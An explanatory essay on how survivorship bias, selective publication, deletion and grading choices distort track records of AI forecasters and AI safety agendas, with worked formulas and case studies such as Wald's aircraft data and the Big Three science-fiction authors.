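# Survivorship bias in judging which AI forecasters and AI safety agendas proved right

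## What survivorship bias does to a track record

Survivorship bias is the error of examining only the cases that lasted or stayed visible, when lasting is related to the result being measured. An investor who averages the returns of today's listed companies leaves out the ones that went bankrupt and overstates what a buyer of shares would have earned. The same error can affect judgements about artificial intelligence. Researchers, company leaders and commentators have published forecasts about AI for decades, and AI safety groups, which work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have pursued many lines of research. When readers, funders and governments look back to decide whom to believe, they see the forecasts that someone kept and the people journalists still quote.

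A fair look back would start with every forecaster, forecast, research agenda or organisation that met a stated rule on a stated starting date, whatever became of it. The standard example of what goes wrong otherwise comes from the Second World War.

### The missing aircraft

The Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that advised the American military, had to work out how vulnerable aircraft were to enemy fire using damage data only from planes that had returned. W. Allen Wallis, a member of the group, later recalled that the military wanted to protect the parts where these planes showed the most hits. His colleague Abraham Wald assumed that hits fell evenly across the plane. If so, a part with few holes on the returning planes was a dangerous place to take a hit, because planes hit there tended not to come back.

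Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that there is very little evidence for the popular story in which Wald overrules the officers and tells them to armour the engines. Wald's wartime memoranda contain a method for estimating what happened to the planes nobody could inspect, but no advice about armour. In one example from the reprinted memoranda, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of the 380, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five.

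Wald supposed that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit had the same chance of bringing a plane down. Call the chance of surviving one hit q. The 20 planes that came home with two hits then stand for 20/q² planes that would have taken two hits if the enemy had fired dummy bullets. Scaling up every group in this way has to account for all 80 planes that took any hits:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

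The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so a hit brought down a plane about 15% of the time, and about 12 of the 20 missing planes fell to their first hit. An inspector on the airfield would have seen 60 damaged planes, all of which had flown home. Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew how many had set out, but people who judge AI forecasters seldom know how many forecasters there were to begin with.

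### The visible hit rate

The hit rate is the share of scored forecasts that turn out correct. Suppose that a share h of all forecasts in a population was right, that a right forecast stays findable with probability r, and that a wrong one stays findable with probability w. A later reader will then observe, on average,

visible hit rate = hr / (hr + (1 − h)w)

If 16 of 40 forecasts were right, the true hit rate is 40%. If the reader has a 90% chance of finding each right forecast (r = 0.9) and a 45% chance of finding each wrong one (w = 0.45), they can expect to find 14.4 right forecasts and 10.8 wrong ones. The visible hit rate is then 14.4 out of 25.2, or 57%.

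If right and wrong forecasts both survive at a rate of 0.45, the reader finds 7.2 right and 10.8 wrong, which is again 40% right. More of the record is missing, but the estimate is still centred on the truth. It is only less precise, because it rests on 18 forecasts instead of 40. The same rule holds in regression, the fitting of a statistical model to data. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* explains that an analyst who uses only the complete cases gets an unbiased estimate if the model is correct and the chance of missing data does not depend on the outcome. If that chance does depend on the outcome, the estimate can be biased. Even a small loss matters if it is one-sided. Removing only four of the 24 wrong forecasts from the full record raises the share that were right from 40% to 44%.

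The formula simplifies to odds form, where the visible odds of being right equal the true odds multiplied by r/w. The bias therefore depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

| True hit rate | Visible if r/w = ½ | Visible if r/w = 1 | Visible if r/w = 2 | Visible if r/w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 60% | 43% | 60% | 75% | 86% |

The column for ½ covers the case in which misses last longer than hits, for instance because critics save embarrassing predictions and nobody saves the dull correct ones. The bias can therefore make a group look worse than it was. It can also change how forecasters rank, but only if their ratios differ. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 40% and a ratio of 2 appears to have a hit rate of 57%, ahead of a better forecaster who got 50% right and left everything online.

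Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe the whole population as a mixture of survivors and non-survivors. If the non-survivors did worse, the average over survivors must exceed the average over everyone. In the example of the 40 forecasts, the 14.8 that vanished had a hit rate of 11%. Financial economists have worried about this bias for decades, but only 1.2% of the 164 papers on language models in finance that Kong and colleagues reviewed mentioned it.

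### Four filters

People use "survivorship bias" loosely for several filters that determine which past forecasts a later reader weighs. Four are worth distinguishing: who spoke publicly, which forecasts can still be found, which have already resolved, and which forecasters later audiences remember.

Many forecasts never enter the record because the people who hold them have no reason to publish. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, illustrates this in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* with ten imaginary people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will leave it out, and nobody will count them as forecasters. Record-keepers can also omit forecasts. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether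 a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, one dataset entered Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

Entry into the profession biases the record in the same direction, because people who expect fast progress have more reason to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 41 public statements made since 2000. AI researchers made 29 of them, including 13 by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The median forecast from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than that from other AI researchers. AI Impacts concedes that some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than selection.

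This filter favours early dates, whether or not they prove right, so its effect on the visible hit rate depends on how fast AI then moves. If progress is slow, the people who spoke up look worse than those who kept quiet. Recent progress has been fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. When progress is this fast, a public record tilted towards early dates makes the field look more accurate than it was.

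Whether a forecast stays findable depends on what happens after publication. Authors delete posts, websites lapse, and papers go into boxes. Wald's memoranda were nearly lost this way. Around 1980, Wallis was moving house and found a box of loose papers from the wartime group, which he gave to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. According to Casselman, DePoy read all of it, judged most of it not worth preserving, and saved only the package by Wald. The rates r and w in the formula describe findability most directly, but the arithmetic works for any filter that lets right and wrong forecasts through at different rates. When one filter follows another, their ratios multiply. If right forecasts are twice as likely as wrong ones to stay findable, and the findable right ones are three times as likely as the findable wrong ones to be remembered, the combined ratio is six, and a true hit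 rate of 40% appears as 80%.

Timing can distort a track record even when no forecasts are missing from it. A forecast that an event will happen by 2040 can prove right as soon as the event happens, but it can't prove wrong before 2040. Lehmann (2025) names this distortion in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and treats it as a form of survivorship bias.

People remember a forecaster's one striking success more readily than the misses. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, had correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, and credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's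 *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. Someone who often makes extreme forecasts has more chances of an extreme success, but also misses more often. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Two laboratory experiments and the newspaper data fit the model.

Press coverage also skews which forecasters people remember. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, says that the media flock to confident pundits with a strong story, and that these pundits forecast less well on average than those who hedge. If he is right, the forecasters people remember are worse than forecasters as a whole, and a sceptic who judges all experts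 by the famous ones will be too harsh.

### Hindsight and grading

Hindsight bias differs from survivorship bias because it can occur even when no cases are missing. People misremember their earlier predictions as closer to what happened, as Groß and Bayen (2021) describe in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*. They also judge an outcome to have been more probable once they know it occurred, an effect Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. Someone with all 40 forecasts from the example could still make both mistakes. An exact, dated text corrects a false memory of what a forecaster wrote, but survivorship bias remains if the archive is missing half of the failures.

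Grading is a further source of error. *AI 2027* is a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, 75% when they averaged over individual predictions, and 84% when they took the median. Each figure covered all the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the least flattering figure in their headline, and later data moved their estimate to about 75%.

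How a forecast is tested can matter more than how the results are averaged. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew. That is a fair test of the advice. A grader who looked only at accuracy in reading scans would be testing a different claim and might reach a different verdict.

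### Scoring terms

A forecast resolves when its outcome becomes definite and someone can score it. A forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 resolved when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at that year's contest.

On 4 September 2026, one of the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger had come true, a hit rate of 20%, and six more were still open. Depending on how those six turn out, the final hit rate could be anywhere from 9% to 64%. The site logs only what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so its hit rate can't be used as an estimate for AI forecasts in general.

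Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Tetlock found that political experts were overconfident, since events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier, a meteorologist, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice as large. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale in common use now. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every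 time would have had perfect calibration but a much worse score, 0.21 on the current scale, because those forecasts would not have distinguished the occasions when it rained from those when it did not.

Missing forecasts distort all of these measures. Suppose the forecaster had given each of the 40 forecasts a probability of 60%. Since 40% came true, the forecaster was overconfident, and the Brier score over the full set is 0.28, worse than answering 50% every time. Among the forecasts that survive, 57% came true, so the forecaster looks well calibrated and the score improves to just under 0.25.

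### Why safety agendas are harder to score

A safety agenda is a line of AI safety research with a shared aim or method, often spanning several papers and groups. One example is the attempt to understand the inner workings of a neural network well enough to detect dangerous behaviour before it occurs. Agendas usually have no date by which they should succeed, no stated probability of success and no agreed test of it. Without a date, there is no set point at which to judge an agenda, so a slow one looks the same as a failed one. Calibration and Brier scores can't be calculated without a probability, and readers can't tell how likely the researchers thought success was. A group that gave its idea a 5% chance, and pursued it because the payoff would be large, has not made a mistake if the idea fails.

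The worst of these gaps is the lack of an agreed test for whether a prediction came true. Even dated forecasts of "human-level AI" lack one, because researchers define the phrase differently. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) cites Pei Wang, who took it to mean a system that processes information by roughly the same principles as people do, and Nils Nilsson, who preferred to ask when AI could perform around 80% of jobs at least as well as people. Safety agendas leave even more room for disagreement, since one critic may ask whether an agenda produced a working tool and another whether it changed how companies train their models.

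A reader who has no test for whether an agenda proved right may judge it by whether anyone still works on it. By that standard, every surviving agenda counts as a success. Agendas also stop for reasons that have little to do with merit. The researchers may have solved their problem or given up on it, or the money may have run out while the question was still open. h, r and w have no values for a set of agendas until someone decides which of those endings counts as being right.

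## Choosing whose forecasts to count

Even with a perfect test of whether a forecast came true, someone has to choose whose forecasts to test. It is safest to choose before seeing any results, because a reader who already knows who did well can find a plausible reason for almost any list of names.

In practice, a judge works from a sampling frame, the list the cases come from. Someone might want to assess everybody who forecast human-level AI before 2000 but have only a spreadsheet of quotations that two researchers found. A written rule should specify which people or documents count, what dates are covered, what kind of statement is a forecast, and how to treat repeated forecasts by the same person.

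People can easily break this order without meaning to. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a team planning reports on well-known thinkers asked readers whom to examine. One reader was tempted to name Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, but admitted that this was only because they disagreed with Marcus and expected his record to look bad. The reader would not show a policymaker a comparison put together this way.

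### Every public statement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation then called the Singularity Institute, used about the broadest possible rule for choosing forecasts. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95.

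The 95 forecasts mostly came in different forms, so Stuart Armstrong converted each into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave even odds. If someone had forecast only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Some phrases required judgement, since "within thirty years" could describe a range or name an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited others to redo the conversion from a copy without his figures, and told them to set their criteria in advance. He also disclosed that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by.

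*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes AI Impacts' later, cleaned version of the collection, which has 65 entries. AI Impacts removed duplicates, forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and survey results entered as one person's view. It also cut some material that seemed to come from a biased search, and added forecasts it knew to be missing. The deleted rows remain on a separate sheet, most with a reason, so readers can reverse any deletion they disagree with.

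The cleaning moved the mean of Armstrong's dates from 2040 to 2046 and left the median at 2030. The method of turning statements into dates affected the median more. Armstrong's method can give a person who expects AI "within about 100 years" a date fifty years earlier than a person who expects it "in about 100 years", though both people probably mean much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year at which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, which gave a median of 2037.

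A collection like this can include anyone who publicly forecast a date, whether famous or obscure, right or wrong. It misses people who kept their views private and any public forecasts Wang and Potter failed to find. Nobody knows how many public forecasts there were, so nobody can say what share the 257 represent.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that forecasts by experts looked just like forecasts by everyone else. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing. (They also drew a lesson from the resemblance between failed forecasts and current ones, which has a separate problem to do with timing.)

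The result about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the forecast, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own unexplained judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, matching the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

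An expert who gave reasons for a forecast had therefore been classed as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Grace thought the groups were too mixed to show much about experts, even though such repeat entries made up only a little over 10% of the data and expertise overlapped a good deal with "expert authority".

Armstrong supplied a replacement comparison using four groups from the cleaned data. The share of forecasts putting AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Half of the forecasts from the last group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those from AGI researchers. The groups differed, but Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, and since 2000 the collection has only six futurists and six people in the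 last group. The comparison also covers only predicted dates, so it can't show that any group was more accurate.

Grace had been using the data for other work and probably found the problem that way. If Armstrong and Sotala had published only their charts, outsiders could not have looked for a column in the data.

### Six statements and a survey

The cleaned collection has six statements from before 1980, and all six expected AI in less than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (½)⁶, or 1.6%. On this evidence, the field's early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

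AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the collection's six early statements with an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Michie's 63 respondents, about ten times the number of early statements, gave a median answer of fifty years. Only two of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared had a longer median, and most of the modern ones fell between twenty and forty years. Michie's respondents were apparently no more optimistic than researchers decades later.

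The survey does not seem to have offered any option between twenty and fifty years, so a respondent who expected AI in thirty years had to pick one or the other. A median of fifty means that at least half the respondents chose fifty years or longer, but some of them may have expected AI sooner. If everyone picked the nearest option, the true median was at least 35 years. If they treated the options as upper limits, the true median could have been anything above twenty, in which case the survey and the six statements might not disagree.

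Even on that reading, at least half of Michie's respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. This is decent evidence against the idea that everyone in the early field expected AI soon. The forecasts of six people who chose to publish a date are a poor guide to what their colleagues believed.

### Forecasters who never publish

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, suspects that technology forecasts suffer from a publication bias because pessimists don't make them. Some think a technology is impossible or irrelevant and don't respond to requests for forecasts. Others expect a long wait but are so uncertain about its length that they are reluctant to name a date. Sandberg was commenting on forecasts for cultured meat, which had mostly proved too early. Companies in a young industry also have reasons to publish early dates, since optimism attracts money and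 staff.

Surveys can reach some of the people who would never volunteer a date. AI Impacts matched seven surveys with public statements by similar people and roughly estimated that the survey dates were about a decade later overall. Among AI researchers interviewed individually, the median was 2062, compared with 2051 in similar statements. In a survey linked to a 2009 AGI conference, the median was 2040, compared with 2033. The gap in a third survey was 23 years. In a fourth, AGI researchers gave a date two years earlier than the one in the matching statements. The remaining three surveys fell within the expected range.

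The real gap could be larger. Survey respondents usually give the year by which they think AI has an even chance of arriving. Someone speaking in public may discuss a later year, and the dataset records that year even if they privately expect AI much sooner.

Sandberg's pessimists may ignore surveys too, but a survey's organiser knows how many people received it. Suppose 200 researchers receive a survey and 80 reply, of whom 48 (60%) expect human-level AI within thirty years. The share among all 200 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on what the other 120 think. That range is too wide to be much use on its own, but nobody can calculate even a range like this for a collection of public statements.

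Researchers who keep quiet escape scoring altogether, so a hit rate for public forecasters can't stand in for the judgement of the profession.

### Writers famous for something else

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who make claims about the far future by asking how good past thinkers had been at predicting it, and warned against looking only at those who are famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the challenge in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

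Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction, a phrase he vaguely remembered, and using the names that came up. All three thought hard about future technology, but readers admired them for their stories rather than the accuracy of their essays. He reasoned that their record should show how well thoughtful people can forecast without special training or notable luck.

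The consultancy Arb Research searched 475 files for predictions, with software and by hand. The files covered about a third of the three authors' non-fiction and none of their fiction. Graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Leech (2022) judged the writers neither great nor terrible in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*.

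The hit rates below come from Karnofsky's published counts of predictions looking at least 30 years ahead. He leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, but the second row includes them as wrong predictions.

| Predictions counted | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a clear verdict | 44% (23 of 52) | 47% (129 of 277) | 32% (19 of 60) |
| All, with ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong | 35% (23 of 66) | 40% (129 of 325) | 28% (19 of 67) |
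| Technology only | 73% (11 of 15) | 51% (85 of 167) | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Difficult only | 48% (10 of 21) | 58% (14 of 24) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| Difficult, about technology and dated | 83% (5 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Asimov's hit rate ranges from 35% to 83% under the same grades, depending on which predictions one counts. Clarke has a higher hit rate than Asimov overall and on difficult predictions, but a lower one on technology. Someone who had already seen the table could defend either man as the better forecaster, which is a good argument for choosing in advance which predictions to compare. Pooling the three authors gives 44%, but Clarke made 277 of the 389 predictions with a clear verdict, so the pooled figure mostly describes Clarke.

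There is no agreed benchmark for a good score, so Karnofsky judged by how surprising the correct predictions were. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were much less surprising, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky considered Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between.

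In comments on Karnofsky's post, readers on the online forum LessWrong questioned whether the choice of authors was as neutral as it looked. One suggested that writers enter the Big Three only decades after their main work, and that someone whose imagined future had started to look ridiculous would struggle to get in. The commenter cited C. S. Lewis, whose space novels picture other planets in a way that now seems absurd. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist who often discussed the future on television, and doubted that anyone else from the 1960s had a better record. If so, Asimov is a poor stand-in for the ordinary thoughtful person, though Heinlein's results suggest that writers did not need much foresight to enter the Big Three.

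The missing two-thirds of the non-fiction could also have biased the hit rates. Arb used only what it could get in digital form, and if people were more likely to digitise essays that had aged well, the rates are too high.

Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that collecting the texts took five of the project's roughly eight person-weeks, and tested whether language models could do the rest. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 15. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same grade. The number o1 found varied between 12 and 17 between runs, partly because it's often unclear where one prediction ends and another begins. Models have improved much since then, and if extraction took little work, a judge could score dozens of authors instead of three, but Spicer expected collecting the texts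 to remain slow.

### Wikipedia's futurists

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion a few months after Karnofsky. As Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, quotes him, Luu wanted a set of forecasters he had not picked himself, so he used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made too few predictions, or predictions too vague or too distant, for a reliable percentage. Luu also excluded six people on the list, several because he could not easily find predictions to grade.

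Using a list that somebody else compiled, such as Wikipedia's list of futurists, protects against picking favourites, but that list still selects for people who are famous as futurists, and Wikipedia's editors revise it afterwards. If Tetlock is right that the media favour weaker forecasters, the list will make people who think about the future look worse at forecasting than they are.

Every futurist on the list did badly, so Luu had nobody to compare them to. He added forecasters he remembered as having a decent record, including the programmer Steve Yegge (whom he scored at 50%), the economist Bryan Caplan (100%), and Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s. Luu admitted that relying on memory could introduce quite a few biases. This is a serious problem because he used the comparison to reach his main conclusion, that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply while poor ones apply one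 or two big ideas to everything. He is unlikely to have thought of an engineer who knew the subject deeply and still forecast badly.

Luu defends including Yegge on the grounds that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. This is a sensible check because it excludes the successes that drew attention to Yegge. It does not help with Caplan, who won all 23 of his settled bets largely by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. People can learn from his record which bets to avoid, but they can learn little from it about how to foresee a large change.

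Luu and the defenders of Karnofsky's approach disagree about how to grade forecasts, including Kurzweil's, as well as which forecasters to select. Luu thinks near misses should count as wrong. He also objects that Arb marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict. When he counted near misses as wrong, the three novelists still scored well above the futurists he graded. Some of the remaining gap must come from Luu's stricter reading of what each prediction meant, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

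*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a response on LessWrong, argues that Luu reads forecasts too strictly. If someone in 1960 forecast an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, they were technically wrong, but in a very different way from someone who expected an event by 1965 that has still not happened. One commenter was at first annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade any forecast that expressed doubt. On reflection, the commenter accepted that "may" forecasts are less useful for a track record than firm forecasts or stated probabilities.

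A statement that something "may" happen is nearly impossible to score, but leaving such statements out changes the sample. If a futurist writes fifty sentences with "may" and ten with "will", a grader who keeps only the ten can measure how often the firm forecasts failed, but should not describe the futurist as certain about everything.

Neither sample is much evidence about forecasters who work carefully and state probabilities. Karnofsky thought that if novelists could forecast tolerably well with almost no effort, AI forecasts based on surveys and long reports deserved to be taken more seriously. LessWrong commenter John Wentworth replied that consultancies and think tanks would be a better comparison. He guessed that they do somewhat worse than the novelists because their authors care more about looking respectable. Commenting on Linch's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the record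 of past futurists should barely change anyone's view of a careful analysis.

One study in Karnofsky's appendix comes closer to what Wentworth wanted. It assessed *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. A single book is a convenient sampling frame because publication fixes the list of forecasts and the authors can't drop the failures later, though fame still influenced which book was chosen.

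### Famous hits and famous misses

Some collections choose forecasts only because they were memorable. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise. Luu found that poor forecasters often used a few apparent hits to sell their next set of predictions.

It is just as easy to collect failed forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, who both warn that AI could be catastrophic, have cited eminent scientists who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, as Ernest Rutherford did with atomic energy. Critics answer that Rutherford's dismissal may have spurred someone else to make the discovery, and that the source for another favourite example, a pessimistic remark about flight by Wilbur Wright, is doubtful. These objections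 may be fair, but a determined critic can find a reason to excuse almost any failed forecast.

Such cases prove that leading experts can be badly wrong, but they can't show how often, because nobody collects the cases where an eminent scientist dismissed a technology and it never came. Sceptics about AI have the same problem when they cite the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. If a group of researchers had met in the 1960s and issued cautious forecasts, few people would have heard of them.

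Even an apparently random set of old forecasts may have survived because someone liked it. A LessWrong reader discussing Karnofsky's post cited a series of French illustrations from 1899, which imagined life in the year 2000, as proof that ordinary clever people forecast terribly. The reader also mentioned that we know about the pictures mainly because Asimov published a book of them in the 1980s. Another reader judged the imagined machines by their purpose rather than their appearance, and thought more than half the pictures had come true.

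## Recovering deleted, edited and private forecasts

Choosing a fair set of forecasters achieves little if much of what they wrote is unavailable. Websites close, authors delete posts or quietly rewrite them, and some people share their forecasts only with colleagues. A grader has to find out how much is missing and recover as much of it as possible.

### Dead pages and deleted posts

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly a million web addresses that a crawler had recorded between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone, with 16% missing from sites that still worked and 9% lost along with their whole site. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. These figures don't count pages that still load but whose text has changed, so the share that has lost its original wording is higher.

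Web archives can fill some of the gaps. The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, stores dated copies of web pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* checked 5.4 million addresses from the same project, including links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About 26% of all the addresses were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of 16%, leaving 10% with neither a live page nor an archived copy. That share was higher for older material, at roughly 23% of the general sample from 2013.

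A recovery rate like this depends heavily on where the list of addresses comes from. The same article describes a study from Old Dominion University that found that 65% of 27.3 million addresses were dead and that all of the dead ones were recoverable. The researchers took the addresses from the Wayback Machine's index, so pages that nobody had archived could not appear in the sample.

Social media posts disappear faster. Chapekis and colleagues also followed 4.8 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and by mid-June 18% were no longer visible. Users had deleted 7% individually, and the other 11% came from accounts that had closed, gone private or been suspended. Half of the missing tweets vanished within six days, so an archive that saves pages once a month will miss many of them. Tweets from newer accounts with few followers were the most likely to vanish, which suggests that obscure forecasters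 lose more of their record than famous ones. About 6% of the tweets vanished and later came back, so a grader should check a missing post more than once before calling it deleted.

### Do wrong forecasts disappear more often?

No study appears to have measured whether people delete wrong AI forecasts more often than right ones. The closest evidence comes from currency traders. In *Forex trading and Twitter*, Mozetič, Gabrovšek and Kralj Novak (2018) collected almost 15 million tweets about the euro and the dollar over three years and later found that users had deleted 4.7% of them. They then compared the direction tweets favoured after about 750 economic announcements with what the exchange rate did next. Leaving out the deleted tweets did not make either trading companies or individual traders look more accurate.

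One company's account had deleted 11 trading recommendations, all of which would have lost money. The researchers found this account among the heaviest deleters, so it shows that selective deletion happens but not how common it is. They don't report how many of the account's surviving recommendations lost money. If most did, the 11 deleted losses would be weaker evidence of selective deletion. Currency forecasts succeed or fail within hours, whereas someone who posts an AI forecast may have years to forget it or decide to remove it.

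The share of forecasts lost limits how far a hit rate can be distorted, even when nobody knows whether wrong forecasts disappear faster than right ones. Take 100 forecasts, 40 of them right. If authors delete five wrong ones, the visible hit rate rises only to 42%. If 23 wrong ones vanish, matching the share of the 2013 pages still missing after archive recovery, it rises to 52%. Without an archive, 38 could vanish, and the visible rate could reach 65%. Deletion at the traders' rate would barely change a group's average, but it could greatly change one person's record.

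Recovering some deleted forecasts and grading them would give a better answer. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used this approach on a different question. Its main analysis covered only still-accessible posts, so the researchers recovered 404 deleted posts from a separate record of corrections. For the 108 that met their conditions, they found no statistically significant difference in how users' posting changed after a correction. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, but the same check would work for AI forecasts.

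### Silent edits and private forecasts

An edited forecast can be harder to notice than a deleted one because the link still works. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of I/B/E/S, a database of stock analysts' recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of matching records differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name. The changes clustered by the analyst's reputation and the boldness of the recommendation, and they altered the results of tests on past data. Nobody could have detected them from the latest version alone, so a grader working from a list of AI forecasts should keep dated copies of both the list and the original statements.

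Labelled edits cause much less trouble. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a paragraph explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The paragraph is dated, so a reader can set it aside and judge the original text.

Some forecasts never reach an archive. Daniel Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, but then OpenAI hired him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the job limited what he could say in public, and the sequel did not appear while he was there. The team that later produced it as *AI 2027* scrapped one complete version before publishing another. A grader can ask people for dated emails or drafts, but should score private forecasts separately, because people who were right have more reason to come forward and hindsight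 bias affects anyone who relies on memory.

### Where to search

The grader should start by searching every site and account the forecaster is known to have used, including closed ones. For each page, the grader looks for the earliest archived copy and compares it with later copies or any version history on the site. When Todd graded his own article from March 2025, he linked to a Wayback Machine copy from February 2026. That copy shows the wording eleven months after publication, but an earlier copy would be needed to rule out edits before then.

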